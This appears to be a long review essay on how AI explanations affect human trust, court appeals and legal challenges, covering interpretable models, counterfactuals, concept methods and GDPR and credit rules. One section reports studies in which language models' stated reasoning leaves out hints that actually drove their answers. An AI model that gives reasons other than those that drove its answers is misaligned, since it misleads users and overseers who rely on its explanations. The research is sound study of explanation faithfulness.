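Language models can now write an explanation for almost any prediction, in any tone a company wants. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people's decisions. Their 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

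The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the somewhat persuasive version was borderline significant. The extremely persuasive version had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

Participants without explanations followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Explanations seemed to weaken that ability. They led people to follow both kinds of prediction more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so another experiment is needed to confirm the finding. The finding would explain how people could rely more on a model that was right about 70 percent of the time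 without becoming more accurate.

Participants also learned the right answer after every decision. The earlier review by Berger and colleagues suggested that such feedback might help people use explanations well, but here it produced no measurable benefit over 20 cases. Each explanation supported the prediction that GPT-4o had actually made. A fluent explanation can therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing even when the company providing it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

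### Losing a court case

The people in these experiments used a model's advice or decided whether to approve a model. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin instead studied people subject to a decision. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third got no explanation.

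ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports average answers on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

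These changes are fairly large, but people did not simply accept the decisions. If the scales ran from 1 to 7, the average intention to appeal was still above the midpoint in every group, and average emotional trust was still below it. The release does not give the spread of individual answers, so readers cannot convert the changes into standardised effects like those in Haag's meta-analysis. Participants were also responding to an imagined case, and saying they would appeal is much easier than paying a lawyer to do it.

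The general description of the AI lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and the explanation of the specific recommendation lowered it by 0.93, so most of the effect didn't require any information about the person's own case. Someone who knows only how the system works in general has little basis for judging whether it made a mistake in her case.

The researchers attribute most of the extra trust to respect. People who received an explanation felt that the court took them more seriously, and this feeling accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, also links acceptance to how a court treats people. In its two experiments, people saw human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI procedure included a hearing or produced a decision that was easier to interpret.

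### Fair acceptance or discouraged appeals?

One can read the Dublin result as good news. People who lose a case often accept the outcome if they think the process was fair, and a court that explains its decisions treats them better than one that doesn't. Fewer hopeless appeals would also save the losing side money and leave courts more time for other cases.

The same result could mean that explanations discourage people with good grounds for appeal. A polite description of an AI system takes a court very little effort to provide and is no evidence that the ruling was right. If it makes everyone equally less willing to appeal, some wrong rulings that people would otherwise have challenged will stand.

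Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) argue that being able to contest a court's AI both respects people's dignity and helps correct errors. They also point out that people may not contest errors that nobody has explained to them. An explanation could therefore increase justified appeals by showing some people what went wrong, while making others more willing to accept their rulings.

The Dublin experiment can't settle this because it compared people with and without explanations, but not sound rulings with faulty ones. A better design would vary both. Suppose 60 percent of people appeal when they get no explanation, whether the ruling is sound or faulty. If an explanation lowers this to 40 percent for sound rulings but leaves it at 60 percent or higher for faulty ones, it is helping people accept decisions they should accept. If it lowers both figures to 40 percent, it is also suppressing justified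 appeals.

The experiment would need a group that received a courteous message with no information about the AI, to separate the effect of respect from that of the explanation. Participants should also pay a small fee to appeal and win money if the ruling was wrong, to give them a reason to look for the error. The researchers could then check whether people who appealed had identified the real mistake.

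Evidence from actual cases would be better still, but there is very little. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them.

### Why explanations raise trust

People may trust a model more when it comes with an explanation because the explanation makes them feel they understand it. The random highlights in the hotel experiment are consistent with this, since they could make people feel they understood the model without helping them understand it. But Lai and Tan did not ask people how well they thought they understood the model, so the highlights may have increased trust in another way, such as by making the software look more sophisticated.

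Other evidence suggests that understanding and trust are only loosely connected. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a small pilot, people who found an explanation easier to understand also thought they had received fairer information. But understanding correlated only weakly with how fair they thought the decision process was (0.23, not statistically significant). The perceived fairness of the process correlated much more strongly with trust in the decision-maker (0.78). Marusich and colleagues also describe a study in which written stories based on SHAP scores greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with the model.

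A second possible reason is that people look for confirmation of what they already expect. The clearest evidence comes from the law students, who mostly explained their answers by referring to whether race and gender appeared. Their trust was highest when the explanation also contained the facts they had wanted the model to use. The bank's refusal letter citing low income could persuade a borrower in the same way.

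Explanations may also save people effort. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, argue that someone who makes many similar, low-stakes decisions has little reason to examine each one closely. That person may then take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and feel that the AI is responsible for the result.

One study had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and counted how often they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had two opposite effects. People who saw it as more transparent were directly less likely to make this mistake, but they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible, and both attitudes went with making the mistake more often. The study found no comparable effect on how often people corrected their own errors by following good advice.

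This supports the idea that trust and a shift of responsibility contribute to overreliance, but it doesn't show directly that people were saving effort. Nor do the results for the persuasive explanations. People using them as a shortcut might have answered faster, but those who saw the extremely persuasive version took much longer. However, the timer started only after the full explanation had appeared, so some people could have decided before it began.

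### Doubting one's own judgement

An explanation can also change how people see their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, they could make the prediction themselves or hand it to an AI without seeing its answer. Before they started, participants in one of two conditions saw SHAP charts of how the AI generally used each feature, along with three examples, while the rest got no explanation.

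Participants who saw the charts judged their own ability more accurately. They handed more cases to the AI and were better at choosing which ones. The effect appeared mainly when the charts showed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. Seeing this difference made overconfident participants less sure of themselves. For example, a loan officer might notice that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and realise that she has been judging new clients poorly.

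This benefit did not depend on participants understanding the AI better. The finding also complicates the idea that people trust whatever confirms their expectations. The law students rejected a model whose reasoning they thought was improper, while the professionals relied more on one whose reasoning was merely unfamiliar. An expert may therefore defer to unfamiliar reasoning even when her own method is better.

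### Ways to reduce misplaced trust

Clearer information about a model's accuracy may help. Lai and Tan told some people that a model was about 50 percent accurate, which would make it useless for the task. These people still followed the model more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered trust by about 10 percent, to roughly the level with no statement. The model was really 87 percent accurate, so lower trust made people's decisions worse, but the result suggests that people understand a count more easily than a percentage.

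Letting people question a model may also protect them from a one-sided explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six law students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six said they would trust the model, which is close to the result for students who saw the model itself. But six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and users have to think to ask about race.

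Reminders that an AI can be wrong are simpler to add. Marusich and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on a language model more appropriately. Other measures reduced overreliance but made people slower.

Another common suggestion is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they can compare it with their own. This does not completely solve the problem. In Matschak and colleagues' study, some people still abandoned correct initial judgements. The students who solved visual puzzles in Cohen and colleagues' experiment also answered alone first, and the explanation still raised only their confidence. Because participants in both studies had already formed a judgement, neither study shows how much deciding first helped.

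## Do other kinds of explanation work better?

Disclaimers and accuracy figures change how people use an explanation but not the explanation itself. Developers can also replace the explanation. They can use a model that people can read directly, or tell people what would have changed the output, which concepts the model detected, or which past cases resemble the new one. They can also ask a language model to write out the reasons.

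### Models that need no separate explanation

In a May 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models. She says neural networks and boosted trees often have no significant advantage over short rule lists or weighted sums on data made up of meaningful facts, such as those in a loan application. Many developers accept black boxes because they assume a simpler model would predict less accurately, which Rudin calls a myth for this kind of data.

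She draws partly on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. This is all of it:

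```
IF       male and aged 18 to 20                  → arrest
ELSE IF  aged 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 past offences → arrest
ELSE IF  more than 3 past offences               → arrest
ELSE                                             → no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, by making the following sum as small as possible:

```
share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules
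```

The number *λ* is the penalty for each rule in the list. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the list has similar rates of true and false alarms to COMPAS, the proprietary risk score, which uses far more information.

This comparison is limited evidence about complex models because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The result therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy from its secrecy. Rudin's evidence on complexity comes from other studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

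A readable rule can also be unfair. The list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record. But a defence lawyer can see this immediately, and a judge can see which factors the rule leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know they have to allow for it themselves.

Rudin suggests that lawmakers could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A less strict option would be to make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would be. She admits that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a free model with only three rules instead.

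### What readability costs on images

Interpretable models are harder to justify for images. A rule such as "if pixel 40,312 is brighter than 180, predict pneumonia" would be easy to read but useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an image network that passes its calculations through a layer of concepts. A sparse autoencoder describes each part of the image with a few concepts out of 8,192 or 16,384, and the later layers receive only this description. The network also uses B-cos layers, whose output for any one image is exactly a weighted sum of their inputs, so the score for a class equals the sum of the concepts' contributions. For one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow supplied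 4.3 percent of the "school bus" score.

Adding a concept layer to B-cos networks reduced their accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percent. This does not include any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of an ordinary one, so the total loss from making the network interpretable may be larger.

The contributions are exact, but the network is still much harder to use than a points table. Its weights depend on the image, and removing the yellow would also change how much the other concepts count, so subtracting yellow's 4.3 percent would not give the score for a blue school bus. The attributions from the three banks in the earlier example had the same problem.

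### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by stating the effect of a particular change. Wachter and colleagues find one by searching for an altered version of the applicant, *x'*, that gets the desired output and differs as little as possible from the real applicant, *x*:

```
arg min over x', max over λ:   λ × (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

d(x, x') = Σ_k |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k
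```

Here *f*(*x'*) is the model's output for the altered applicant and *y'* is the output she wants. The software raises *λ* until the two are close enough. The distance *d* adds up the changes to all the features, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely people vary on that feature. A change of €1,000 in income therefore counts for less than a change of 1,000 in the number of missed payments. This sum also favours explanations that alter only a few features.

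Suppose a lender approves an application when

```
2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments ≥ 5
```

An applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, so the lender refuses her. It could send her either of these explanations:

- "If your income had been €40,000, we would have approved your loan." Her score would have been 8 − 3 = 5.
- "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved your loan." Her score would have been 6 − 0 = 6.

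Both explanations are true, and the lender chooses which to send. If it sends only the first, she won't learn that one missed payment lowered her score by as many points as another €15,000 of income would have added. She will also have no reason to check whether the lender recorded the missed payment correctly.

The formula does not make this choice neutral. If the MAD is €10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, both changes have a distance of 1. If other applicants' incomes vary more, with a MAD of €20,000, the distance for income falls to 0.5 and the software picks the income explanation. The applicant would then get a different reason under the same lending rule because of other people's incomes. If most applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero, so the formula would divide by zero and the lender has to choose another scale.

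The software must also be limited to possible values. Without a restriction to whole numbers, it could suggest a third of a missed payment for this applicant, which would give her exactly 5 points. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a network that predicted law students' grades. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search suggested values such as 0.3 and −1.0.

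After Wachter and colleagues allowed only 0 and 1 as values for race, the explanations for two of the five students they show included both a higher entrance exam score and being white, so the network's predictions for those students depended on race. The other three explanations did not mention race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not prove it was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

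They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what each person can realistically change. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. An extra €10,000 might mean accepting a promotion for one applicant and years of retraining for another, and the lender's data may not show which. Changing one fact may also affect others. If the lender also counted time in the current job, an applicant who moved to a better-paid post might gain points for her higher income but lose points for her short time in the job.

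A lender with a rule as simple as this one could publish it and let applicants work out all their options. Counterfactuals are more useful when nobody can read the model, but they work poorly on images. The smallest change that switches the model's output from "pneumonia" to "healthy" may be a faint pattern of altered pixels that no doctor could see. Wachter and colleagues say researchers need to learn how to limit the search for counterfactuals to realistic images before anyone can rely on such explanations.

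Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, compared counterfactuals with other explanations. They asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to each approve or reject eight loan applications. One group worked alone, and another saw an AI's prediction along with the AI's confidence and accuracy. Four more groups also saw an explanation: three similar applications, SHAP scores, a rule, or three counterfactuals.

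Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Counterfactuals came closest to improving it, with a p-value of 0.015 against a preset threshold of 0.01. Cau and Spano still conclude that counterfactuals enhanced accuracy, which goes further than their main test supports. People also found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP scores. But the participants acted as loan officers, so the study does not show whether a counterfactual would help a refused applicant get her next loan.

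### Concepts, prototypes and similar cases

Concept-based explanations are meant to show what a model detected as well as where. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to list visible attributes of each class, such as a hornbill's yellow beak. A second program finds these attributes in photographs. For each attribute, the software averages the image network's internal activity over 100 patches that show it and subtracts the average over 100 patches that show other attributes. The resulting pattern of activity represents the concept.

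ConEx then colours the places where this pattern appears and where layer-wise relevance propagation also finds evidence for the class. It weights each concept by how much the class probability *p* falls when the software blanks the concept out:

```
weight = (p − p without the concept) / p
```

If hiding the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak gets a weight of 0.25.

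Elisha and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts by showing 58 participants images with one concept highlighted and asking them to pick the matching concept from five options. Participants were right 72.1 percent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5 and 34.3 percent with two older concept methods and 20 percent expected from guessing. Participants did not have to predict the network's output or find its mistakes, and no group saw ordinary saliency maps.

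ConEx's choice of concepts could also hide a fault in the network. It starts with attributes that ought to distinguish a class and keeps those that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. A network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them might therefore get an explanation about ears and fur. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts that match human ideas may reduce the influence of misleading background cues. That would make the explanation more plausible, but someone checking the network needs to see those cues.

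FaCT learns its concepts from the network's own activity, so it does not depend on such a list. In one example, a network misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, and FaCT showed that concepts resembling a ball, jerseys and limbs had supported both answers. This could help a developer understand the error, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not test this. Their 38 volunteers only rated how interpretable the concepts looked. They rated the concepts much higher than individual channels of a B-cos network. Showing which pixels had activated a concept raised the ratings further, by about half a point out of five for concepts from early layers.

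The researchers also used their own measure, which checks whether a concept responds to similar things in different images, and FaCT did well on it. But Chiaburu and colleagues found that common measures of interpretability mostly give conflicting results, and they argue that no single measure of this kind is enough.

Prototype models explain a prediction by comparing parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. A model may classify a bird as a hornbill, for example, because its beak looks like a stored hornbill's beak. The model uses this comparison to make its prediction, so the explanation should be faithful. But an ordinary neural network still computes the similarity, and it may match two beaks by their lighting when a person would assume it had matched their shape. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that several studies have found such explanations unfaithful. They report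 the same problem with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use those to predict the class.

Developers can also show cases that resemble the new one. A bank might show a loan officer three past applicants with similar incomes and debts, and whether they repaid. These facts can be accurate without revealing which similarity affected the model's output. People in Jeyakumar and colleagues' survey liked similar examples best, but in Cau and Spano's experiment such examples had no measurable effect on decisions.

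### Why new methods keep winning

Romy Müller's review gives the broadest comparison of saliency maps with other kinds of explanation. Twenty-five of the studies it covers compared ordinary maps with extended versions or with other kinds of explanation, and the ordinary maps did worse in 76 percent of them. Similar examples and prototypes usually helped people more than maps did with classifying images, working out which features mattered and detecting biases. Adding concepts to a map helped in every study that tried it.

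There were exceptions. In one study, maps led to more accurate decisions than examples when the AI was wrong but confident. In another, maps worked better when the AI was wrong about familiar images, while examples worked better when it was right about unfamiliar ones.

The 76 percent figure probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives. Müller points out that researchers often design these studies to show off a new method. Even an honest team that has invented a way to name concepts will naturally choose a task in which names help, and may spend more time improving its own display than the saliency map it is compared with. It may also be less keen to publish if the new method loses. Many of the alternatives combine a saliency map with something else, so they may win because they contain more information.

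The percentage also counts wins without measuring their size. In a fairer test, an independent team would choose the task in advance, give each method equal preparation and include a group with no explanation. Cau and Spano came closer to this by comparing four existing kinds of explanation, and found no clear winner.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write up another model's decision, but its only information about that decision is what the developer supplies. If the developer supplies SHAP scores, the write-up explains the decision no better than the scores do, and it may add causes they do not show. If the developer supplies only the applicant's details and the refusal, the write-up can only offer a likely reason, much like the program that cited low income when the bank's model had relied on the postcode.

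A language model can also explain its own answers, and researchers have tested whether the reasons it gives are the ones that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". This made the models more likely to answer "A" on the next question, even when it was wrong. The models' step-by-step reasoning then argued for the wrong answer and systematically failed to mention the pattern.

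Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used a similar test on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Much newer models have since replaced both, and their percentages may differ. The test also shows only that the reasoning left out an important influence, and the reasons it did give may also have influenced the answer.

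An organisation can run the same kind of check on its own system. If a language model rejects a job application and gives a two-year career gap as the reason, an engineer can remove the gap, change nothing else and run the application several times. If the model keeps rejecting it, the gap was not decisive, although it may still have been one of several reasons that were each enough for rejection.

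A written explanation can be useful even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer, provided the reader can check it independently. The students in Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment could do this, but a refused applicant usually can't, and she may believe a false reason because it is fluently written.

### The kinds compared

| Kind of explanation | Faithfulness | Evidence from users | What it is best for |
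|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | Exact, if the model is small enough to follow | People can still miss errors, as they did with a transparent apartment-price model | Checking the whole rule |
| Saliency map or other feature attribution | Varies by method and is hard to verify | Helps people find some shortcuts, with little effect on decisions | Looking for faults in a model |
| Counterfactual | Exact for the change it describes, but leaves out other reasons | No significant gain in accuracy on loan decisions, and harder to understand than SHAP scores | Planning what to change before applying again |
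| Concepts | Exact contributions in FaCT, approximate in most other methods | People can recognise the concepts, but few studies test whether they make better decisions | Finding out what a model detected |
| Prototypes and similar examples | Often doubtful, because the model's idea of similarity remains unexplained | Usually beat saliency maps, but had no measurable effect on loan decisions | Comparing a new case with known ones |
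| Written by a language model | Can leave out the reason that decided the answer | A large gain on law-school questions, but small or no gains in other tasks | Setting out an argument that the reader can check |

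## Can these explanations support a legal challenge?

To challenge a refusal, an applicant has to show that it was wrong, and knowing how the model reached it may not be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues examine what would be enough. Earlier researchers had worked out the mathematics of recourse, in which the applicant changes her circumstances, in detail, but had given little formal treatment to contestation, in which she shows that the refusal was wrong.

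### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues compare what the bank did with two standards:

```
perfect decision:        approve if y = 1
best possible estimate:  approve if p(x) > τ
actual decision:         approve if p̂(x̃) > τ
```

Here *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. *p*(*x*) is now the true probability that someone with her features repays, and *τ* is the bank's threshold. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the bank uses its model's estimate, *p̂*. It also has to rely on *x̃*, her features as recorded, which may contain mistakes.

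Suppose the bank requires a 0.7 probability of repayment and the model gives an applicant 0.62, but 80 percent of people with her features repay. The refusal is wrong by the bank's own standard, even if she is one of the 20 percent who would default. If 0.62 is the true figure, the refusal meets that standard even if she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision that is wrong by the bank's standard "epistemically contestable" and one that misjudges what she would actually do "normatively contestable".

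Both standards measure the bank's decision against its own aims and do not address whether the threshold is fair. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because they expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, and a bank that wants customers who repay should be willing to correct such mistakes.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Many scholars expect explanations to help by revealing something that conflicts with common sense. In one example, a model trained on German credit data refused a person who asked for 1,344 but would have approved them for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that borrowing more makes someone a safer customer.

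Refusing one application and approving a nearly identical one looks absurd, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If the two deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be a mistake, and it could be the approval.

A small example adapted from Freiesleben and colleagues shows how. Suppose each applicant has one feature, *x*, between 0 and 1, the true probability of repaying equals *x*, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates this probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have passed at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. But the bank should refuse applicants at both points, so the explanation has exposed a mistake that benefits other applicants.

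LIME can show even less. For an applicant at *x* = 0.6, it correctly shows that raising *x* lowers the model's estimate, although a higher *x* should raise it. The model's estimates are therefore wrong around that point, but the model still rightly approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

The third method they consider, Anchors, looks for a short rule under which the model nearly always gives the same decision in similar cases. An applicant might object that the rule conflicts with a good reason to approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this objection, too, reveals only a mistake in some similar case, not necessarily hers.

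That conclusion seems too strong if the applicant has large savings and the bank really should approve everyone who does. In that case, refusing her was a mistake. Their counterexample avoids this because its applicant does not meet the condition in the rule. But her proof would come from the rule about savings, which she would have to persuade the bank to accept, and the Anchors explanation would add little.

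The German example also comes from a poor model. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let a decision tree grow without limit, and it was 68 percent accurate on data in which 70 percent of people were good credit risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. A competent lender's model should give strange results less often, though the logical point would still apply when it did.

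### Three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal

**Wrong data.** The refused applicant in the earlier example scored 3 when she needed 5, because a missed payment had cost her 3 points. Suppose the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, and her bank statement proves she paid on time. Her correct score would be 6, which is enough for approval, so the lender couldn't defend the refusal without questioning its own rule.

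Some mistakes do not change the result. If her income were €20,000 instead of €30,000, her score would rise only from 1 to 4 and she would still be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

A plain list of her recorded data would have shown her the mistake without explaining the model, but a counterfactual about her income would not have led her to it.

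A model considers a fixed set of features, so it can leave out relevant facts that a person could take into account. A student accused of cheating can show her professor earlier drafts. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, but the bank's model may have no input for it, so she has to argue that the contract raises her chance of repaying above the threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds for a decision threshold of 0.5 but can fail for a bank that requires a 0.7 probability of repayment. Suppose 75 percent of a group would repay, so the bank lends to everyone and is wrong 25 percent of the time. New evidence then splits the group into equal halves with repayment rates of 90 and 60 percent. The bank refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid,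 so 35 percent of its decisions are now wrong.

The bank still gains from the evidence. If it earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, as before, its expected profit per applicant rises from $50 to $100. A lender therefore has a good reason to consider new facts, but those facts won't always help the applicant.

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes two models with comparable performance on a diabetes dataset that agreed on 94 percent of their predictions. For the other 6 percent, the result depended on which model the developer chose.

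Suppose a bank could equally well have used any of 100 models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. If she should be approved, 70 of the models are wrong, and if she should be refused, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

Disagreement among the models is weaker evidence than a false record. The minimum chance of a mistake that it guarantees equals the smaller group's share of the models, which can't exceed 50 percent. Disagreement alone can't show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. Even if all 100 models agree, the refusal could be wrong, because they could share the same fault. A close split is still a strong argument for having a person review the case and for giving more weight to any new facts the applicant offers.

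Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is strongest for personal data, which the CJEU has confirmed people can check. It is more speculative for disagreement between models, where they rely mainly on a recital about minimising errors.

### From feature scores to principal reasons

A United States lender with a complex model can use feature scores, such as SHAP values, to find the principal reasons for an adverse action notice. It drops the features that helped the applicant, combines the remaining ones that describe the same thing, ranks the results by how much they hurt the applicant, and translates the top few into phrases such as "length of employment".

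The ranking depends on whom the lender compares her with. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two comparisons for scoring systems. A lender can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and she scores 42:

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
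|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 14 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 22 | 22 |

Compared with all applicants, her main problem is her payment history, where she is 15 points behind. It is also true that her main problem is her time in the job, where she is 12 points behind, when she is compared with those who just passed.

Combining features can also change the order of the reasons. If three features about card balances lower a score by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, each ranks below a short time in the job that lowers it by 0.05. Combined as "card balances", they lower it by 0.10 and become the first reason.

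Different methods can therefore give an applicant different reasons, and the choice of method affects what she does next. If the notice mentions only her job, she may never check her payment history, where the lender's mistake is. She also can't win just by producing the other ranking, because the commentary accepts both comparisons. She would have a better case if she could show that the model never used the factor in the notice. Fresz and colleagues say there is no established way to choose between conflicting explanations.

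A lender could reduce the problem by choosing its method before it sees any applications and keeping a record of the choice. It could also name every factor that ranks first under either comparison. In this example that would mean giving two reasons, and up to four are useful according to the commentary.

### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that the usefulness of a post-hoc explanation depends on whether the people giving and receiving it want the same thing. A developer looking for a fault in her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get. A bank that has refused a customer may prefer an explanation that gives the customer nothing to dispute. They call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial.

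The bank does not have to lie. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues show how much each choice can matter:

- Four attribution methods gave clearly different explanations of one prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first feature in the data, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth.
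- With a common type of black-box model, each person in a German credit dataset had more than 100 counterfactual explanations.
- For a typical person in the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for a simpler model that gave the same decision.
- In an artificial example, changing SHAP's comparison group moved almost all of the credit from one feature to another.

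The bank that relied on postcodes might use this freedom to tell the applicant, truthfully, that it would have approved a much smaller loan, without mentioning the postcode.

An outside examiner could check the explanations by running the model herself. But Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are useless to anyone who can query the model, because she can test it directly. For example, she could change the postcode on a thousand applications and count how many decisions changed. The researchers conclude that lawmakers who don't want to give companies this much discretion should require interpretable models.

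An explanation can help a legal challenge by suggesting to an examiner which of many features to test first. It also commits the bank to a statement, and if a test shows that statement to be false, the applicant has evidence that the bank broke its duty to give accurate reasons. An explanation is much less useful to the applicant on her own, because she usually can't run the model and sees only the explanation the bank has picked. Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom lenders have to choose an explanation, but they did not study how often lenders take advantage of it.

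Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the bank wants to correct its mistakes. If it doesn't, the applicant needs someone who can make the bank produce the evidence.

### Explanation or justification?

Some legal scholars think lawmakers have asked for the wrong thing. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes how a person reaches a decision from the reasons they give to defend it. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the activity of her neurons. Górski calls technical explanation on its own a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply without telling its customer anything she can use.

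A justification for refusing a loan would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that leads from them to the refusal. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. A bank that used postcodes would therefore have to argue that an address is relevant financial information. A SHAP score of −0.17 for the postcode shows that it affected the model's output, but not that it is relevant to the consumer's finances.

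Górski also mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families and officials relied on results they could not explain. If officials had been required to justify each decision, they could not have simply cited the system's output. Górski says Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

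But a justification can be plausible without being faithful, like the bank's letter about low income. Górski suggests that language models could help write justifications, supported by rules that encode expert knowledge, which would make such letters easy to produce. A duty to justify is therefore safer as an addition to the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" than as a replacement for it. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) treats justification as a legal requirement alongside explainability.

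Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, judge explanation tools by the purposes that giving reasons is supposed to serve in law. For the person affected, giving reasons supports due process and acknowledges her as someone who can respond. A list of feature scores does little for either purpose if she can't tell from it how to reply.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study that showed current explanation methods to legal experts, supports part of this criticism. The experts found problems with the explanations' clarity, content and usefulness to people exercising their rights. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They also found some gaps in the experts' technical knowledge, which may explain some of the difficulty.

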